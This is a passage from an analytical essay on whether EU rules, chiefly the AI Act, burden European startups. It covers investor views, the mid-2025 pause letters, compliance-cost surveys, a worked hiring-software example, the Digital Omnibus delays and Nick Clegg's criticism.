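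Estonian investors were pressing the same cause when he wrote. Two days after his essay appeared, the country's venture capital association and its founders' society sent a minister a joint appeal on Estonia's priorities for the 28th regime (EstVCA, 2026). Tamkivi may well favour EU Inc, since it would fit his argument for harmonised standards, but this is not his stated view.

### Plural's €1 billion and the shortage of capital

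Tamkivi has said more about money than about company law. Plural raised €1 billion in November 2026, almost four times the €260 million of its first fund in 2022. About two-thirds will go to new early-stage investments and the rest to companies it already owns shares in. Tamkivi expects the early-stage fund to make 25 to 35 investments, roughly as many as the first fund's 31, so most of the extra money will go toward larger investments in each company. He said a startup working on fusion, hypersonic flight or chips may need well over $20 million to reach its first milestone, while €1.5 million is often enough for a software startup.

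At that scale, the cost of registering a company is negligible, but energy may still matter. Dragos, in *tax the rich*, a newsletter that interviewed Tamkivi, calls Europe's fragile energy production "the foundation of everything".

His partner Pierre-Dimitri Gore-Coty was more specific about what Europe lacks. A decade ago, he said, European founders had to turn to American investors for a $10 million round, and now they usually do so at around $200 million. He still sees too little capital for large companies whose progress is technical rather than commercial. In *Plural confirms the rumours of a new €1bn fund* (Butcher, 2026), he proposes more government purchases from startups and more investment by European pension funds. Plural would gain from both, since it owns shares in Helsing, his example of a company whose government orders attract private money. The Fortune essay contains neither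 proposal, and Gore-Coty's remarks are not evidence of Tamkivi's views.

Plural's success is limited evidence about Europe as a whole. Roughly half of the €1 billion came from European investors, by Gore-Coty's account, and the firm also invests in Britain, outside the EU. But the wider trend is similar. According to the Centre for European Reform (CER 2026), venture investment in European startups nearly quadrupled between 2015 and 2025, and more technology workers now move from the United States to Europe than the other way. This growth in investment happened while the notaries kept their fees and the EU added new digital laws, so neither can have been an absolute barrier, though investment might have grown faster without them.

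Many founders want to get rid of both. At the Slush startup conference in Helsinki on 19 November, more than 40 of them, whose companies are together worth over €100 billion, called for more European capital, EU Inc and lighter regulation of smaller businesses. Butcher (2026) reports in *Tech founders worth €100bn tell Europe to get its sh\*t together* that one of the initiative's backers, Johannes Reck of the travel company GetYourGuide, also wants to scale back the AI Act. Uuk and Tamkivi had warned in 2025 against bundling reforms that help startups with others that don't. Reck, who has built a large European company, evidently thinks changing the AI Act would help startups.

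## The case that the AI Act burdens European startups

Uuk and Tamkivi defended the AI Act's rules for the largest models, but few European startups build such models, and most make products. When their founders complain about the Act, it is often about the duties on high-risk AI systems, the overlap with other EU laws, or the difficulty of finding out what the law requires of them. Even if Uuk and Tamkivi are right that Google can afford to test its models, that does not address these complaints.

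Gabriele Mazzini, who led the drafting of the Act at the European Commission and left in July 2024, thinks the law is "perhaps too broad" (Spence, *The inside story of the EU's AI Act*). He said the Parliament and the Council kept adding obligations when they should have been refining the text. Large corporations have the lawyers to cope, he said, but for startups "compliance costs could be prohibitive", though he gave no figures. He also has a reason to blame the other institutions, since the Commission's 2021 proposal, which was his own work, already treated hiring software as high-risk. He still thinks that choice was sound, but doubts that the requirements are specific enough for so many different uses.

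In *Trump is a gift to European AI*, Kilian and Rothe (2025) wrote that there was broad agreement that a decade of European technology regulation, ending with the AI Act, was "far too onerous". Rasmus Rothe invests in AI companies through Merantix Capital. Robert Kilian runs CertifAI, which sells AI testing and could gain customers from the Act. But they wrote that the Act "does not affect 80-90% of enterprises", because most either use nothing that the law counts as AI or have only transparency duties. They gave no source for this figure. It covers businesses in general, so the unaffected share of AI startups must be smaller.

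The trade group DigitalEurope objected to a different part of the law, the rules for foundation models (large general-purpose models). In late 2023, it urged lawmakers not to regulate Europe's young developers of these models "out of existence", according to ITPro's *European AI startups risk being “regulated out of existence”*. But it strongly supported rules for high-risk uses. A law written that way would have spared the model makers but kept all the duties on a startup selling hiring software. More than 150 executives had also attacked the draft in June 2023. A researcher in AI ethics replied in Fortune (2023) that without the rules, "the full weight of compliance requirements" would fall on developers and deployers. If the researcher meant the rules for model makers, this is a better argument for Tamkivi's position than most in his essay, because it gives product startups a reason to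 want those rules.

### The letters asking for a pause

European founders and investors signed the two public letters of mid-2025. Johannes Schildt, who founded the Swedish healthcare company Kry, drafted the 30 June letter, and close to 30 industry leaders backed it. They included the head of the legal AI company Legora and a partner at the venture firm Visionaries Club, according to Sifted. Julia Elf, a co-founder of Schildt's new company, said that big companies can afford compliance departments but startups may not be able to, and that investors may avoid European firms because of the extra risk.

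Alexandru Voica of Synthesia, which also backed the letter, argued against the Act by warning that without a harmonised baseline each country would interpret the rules differently, "splintering the single market". Tamkivi had also complained about this fragmentation, but he and Uuk had presented a common code for AI models as a remedy.

The second letter became public on 3 July (Euronews, 2025). It came from the EU AI Champions Initiative, a group led by the American venture firm General Catalyst. Quinn reports in *Tech Leaders Call to ‘Stop the Clock’ on EU AI Act* that 49 business leaders signed it. They asked for a two-year pause on the duties for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. The signatories include the heads of Airbus and Mercedes-Benz, but also those of Mistral, the German model developer Black Forest Labs, the HR software company Personio and the Estonian energy-storage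 company Skeleton Technologies. Kilian signed for the German AI Association. Mistral and Black Forest Labs nevertheless signed the code of practice later.

The July list includes none of the American technology giants that Uuk and Tamkivi blamed for the pressure on Brussels, and nobody from Plural. Press reports of the June letter don't mention anyone from Plural either, but they name only some of the signatories.

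The critics wanted different things from a pause. In Sifted's *Startups rally against AI Act ahead of crunch EU meeting* (2025), Karl Rosander of the Swedish dronemaker Nordic Air Defence said the Act needed a complete rethink, although it exempts AI built exclusively for military use. A co-founder of the music company Epidemic Sound told Sifted in the same article that more time was needed so that the code would protect copyright better, which would mean stricter rules. Schildt's group asked for a delay, not repeal, according to FinTech Weekly's *EU AI Act Faces Backlash from Startup Leaders Demanding Implementation Pause*. On 9 July, 52 civil society organisations, experts and academics responded with their own letter opposing any delay, EDRi's *European Commission must champion the AI Act amidst simplification pressure* (2025).

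### What European AI startups sell

*European AI Competitiveness Beyond Frontier Models* (Lemke, 2026), from the think tank interface, has the best recent data on these companies. It sorts 24,468 AI startups in the EU, Britain, Switzerland and the United States by the market they serve. About 29% of those in the EU sell general business software, including tools for hiring, marketing, legal work and data analysis. Another 14% work in healthcare and life sciences.

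These markets don't match the Act's risk categories. Lemke counts both a program that ranks job applicants and one that writes advertisements as business software, but only the first is high-risk. Her data support the claim that most European AI startups make products, but cannot show how many of those products are high-risk. The data also lean towards venture-funded companies that sell to other businesses, and only 5% of the startups focus on consumers.

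Like Tamkivi, Lemke names access to growth capital and barriers within the single market among the most important hurdles for European startups. Estonia is among the EU countries with the most AI startups per person.

### A ten-person company that sells hiring software

Suppose ten people sell a program that ranks job applicants. Once the high-risk rules apply, the company must:

- identify what could go wrong, such as unfair rejection of older applicants, and reduce each risk to an acceptable level
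- train and test the program on suitable data, and check the data for bias
- write technical documentation, and make the program keep logs
- tell customers how accurate the program is and where it fails
- give recruiters a way to understand, overrule and stop it
- protect it against errors and intruders
- run a quality management system covering all of this
- complete a conformity assessment and register the program in the EU database
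- monitor the program after sale and report serious incidents

The company can do the conformity assessment itself, because the Act doesn't require an outside assessor for hiring software. So its burden doesn't come from the independent testing that Uuk and Tamkivi defended.

The Act gives small firms some relief by letting them use a simpler form of technical documentation and giving them priority access to regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision. The 2024 Act also allowed a simplified quality management system, but only for firms with fewer than ten staff, so this company would have narrowly failed to qualify. The Commission later proposed extending that option to all small and medium-sized companies.

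Estimates of compliance costs are weak. According to ITPro, the Commission's data suggest a cost of about €300,000 for a small or medium-sized company launching a single AI product. Liebl and Klein (2022), in *AI Act Impact Survey*, asked startups for their estimates, and 63 answered. Half of the answers fell between €160,000 and €330,000, and almost a fifth of respondents expected higher costs. That range matches an assumption in the Commission's impact assessment, which some respondents may have known. Respondents were also guessing about a draft law with no technical standards. One French startup called the cost "not estimable" because it had four people and nobody responsible for quality.

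Even so, the figures point to a weakness in Tamkivi's essay. Registration fees in Belgium and Estonia differ by about €800, while the estimated compliance cost is 200 to 400 times that, or 11% to 22% of a €1.5 million seed round. A tenth of that estimate would still be at least 20 times the difference in fees. But every startup has to register, while only some sell high-risk systems. Barriers to hiring and selling across borders could also cost more than either the fee difference or compliance.

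The fines could make it cheaper to ignore the law than to comply. With €1 million in annual turnover, the company would risk at most €30,000 for most breaches, far less than the estimated cost of compliance. *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025) lists "calculated non-compliance" among the themes of its interviews with companies and civil society groups. But authorities can also take a product off the market, and a large employer is unlikely to buy hiring software that breaks the law.

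Maria Zerhusen, head of research at Empion, an HR startup they interviewed, called the requirements "by no means unfeasible" and said Empion had long regarded documentation as part of good engineering. This suggests that a well-run company might spend much less than the estimates, because it already does some of the work. But Empion sells to employers, so it has good reason to sound well prepared. Zerhusen also complained that Germany had not yet set up the authorities that would supervise the company.

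Testing for bias can also be legally difficult. To check whether the program disadvantages an ethnic minority, the company may need data on applicants' ethnicity, and the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, restricts the use of such data. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, told Hacker and colleagues that this creates a "compliance dilemma". The EU has since widened the legal basis for using such data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

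### Surveys, interviews and overlapping laws

The high-risk duties don't apply yet, so most evidence of their effect on startups comes from forecasts. The most detailed is Liebl and Klein's survey for appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes AI use. In late 2022, they surveyed 113 startups from six EU countries, along with 15 venture capital firms. A third of the startups expected their main product to count as high-risk, whereas the Commission had assumed that 5% to 15% of AI systems would. About half of the startups expected the Act to slow their AI development, and about 16% expected it to help their business.

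Liebl and Klein report in their summary that 16% of startups were considering leaving the EU or giving up AI, but the figure in the body of the report is around 12%. They also found that 73% of the investors surveyed expected European AI startups to become less competitive, but that is only ten or eleven firms.

About a third of the startups had not studied the Act before the survey, and 45% described their own system as general-purpose AI, though the final law imposes general-purpose AI duties on far fewer companies. The organisers, who included national AI associations, used the results to ask lawmakers for a narrower high-risk category. One anonymous investor reported more than an expectation, saying it had already moved its first major high-risk AI startup from the EU to the United States because of the coming rules. This is the kind of harm critics fear, although it is a single case.

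Hacker and colleagues asked about the final law. In September and October 2025, they held 15 interviews and a workshop with 15 participants, choosing people to cover a range of views. This method can show what kinds of problem exist but not how common they are. The German AI Association, for which Kilian had signed the July letter, supported the study. Even so, the companies mostly welcomed the Act's aims. The software company SAP preferred one European law to 27 national ones, and Tamkivi reasons the same way.

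They complained about duplication and uncertainty. The online bank N26 estimated that the Act's conformity assessment overlaps by about 90% with what German banking rules already require, so N26 has little new to do in substance but may have to document the same work twice. Doreen Soeder of Tiplu, whose software already falls under medical device rules, wanted one assessment covering both laws. She also said her company didn't know how it would be audited, so it couldn't decide which preparations to make now.

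Graux, Garstka and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework*, a study for the European Parliament's industry committee. They compared the Act with other EU laws on data, online services and cybersecurity, and found each law well targeted but the combination needlessly complex. For example, a public employer that bought the hiring software might have to assess its effects on fundamental rights under the AI Act and on personal data under the GDPR, with different procedures and supervisors. Graux and colleagues suggested that authorities recognise each other's assessments, much as Tamkivi and Uuk wanted countries to accept each other's documents. They thought the combined burden might fall hardest on European startups, but their legal analysis didn't measure that burden.

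In October 2026, Vittorio Colao, a former Italian minister for innovation, called the AI Act too complex and said the GDPR had been a problem for AI, according to *Vittorio Colao on AI and copyright* (Constantin, 2026).

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In November 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify EU digital laws. The part that amends the AI Act took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. It also eased requirements for some categories of business, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The main dates are now:

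| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Two new bans | None | 2 December 2026 |

*Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amendments, says the duties for general-purpose models remain because the Omnibus rolled back nothing already in force. Orrick adds that the AI Office gained a larger enforcement role. In *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, the Slovenian regulator AKOS likewise describes the changes as mainly new deadlines and clearer powers for authorities, with the risk-based approach intact.

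The July signatories had asked for a two-year delay to both the high-risk rules and the rules on general-purpose models. The EU delayed the high-risk rules by 16 or 12 months and did not delay the rules on models. Tamkivi and Uuk got what they wanted on models, though there is no evidence that their essay influenced the decision. They had not asked for a delay to the high-risk rules, and it is unclear whether they counted those rules among the safeguards they wanted to keep. The Omnibus left slow company registration, their main example of red tape, to EU Inc.

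For the hiring company, the Omnibus mostly delays the cost of compliance. The duties remain, and National Law Review warns against treating the change as a broad pause. The extra time is useful if the missing standards and national authorities arrive before December 2027, because their absence caused much of the companies' uncertainty. But a company that prepared early, as Empion did, has paid for compliance sooner than its competitors and before the law required it.

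### Nick Clegg's mixed position

Nick Clegg shares much of Tamkivi's diagnosis but is critical of the Act. He is a former British deputy prime minister and former president of global affairs at Meta, and is now a partner at the venture firm Hiro Capital. He called the Act a "dog's dinner" at a conference in Amsterdam on 24 September 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Nick Clegg says AI labs can't keep marking their own homework*). He said the Commission had proposed it before ChatGPT existed, and lawmakers then added rules for generative AI when they should have asked whether they needed a different law. He thinks the result could put European AI companies at a significant disadvantage. His criticism covers the part of the law that Tamkivi defended.

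Yet Clegg also said AI labs cannot go on "marking your own homework". He called for basic standards of transparency, testing and accountability that apply to everyone, though not necessarily for the pre-release testing that the code of practice requires for the most capable models. His support for outside checks doesn't come from the fears that drive the Future of Life Institute, and a month later he dismissed technology leaders' dire warnings about AI as "apocalyptic hyperbole" (Lester, 2026, *AI warnings by tech leaders are ‘apocalyptic hyperbole’, says Sir Nick Clegg*).

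Clegg blames Europe's weakness in AI on a lack of capital and a fragmented market, not a lack of talent. He points out that the EU has 27 national data protection authorities, and that Germany alone has 17, all applying the GDPR. If enforcement of the AI Act's high-risk rules were similarly divided, a startup selling hiring software in ten countries could face ten interpretations of the same duties.
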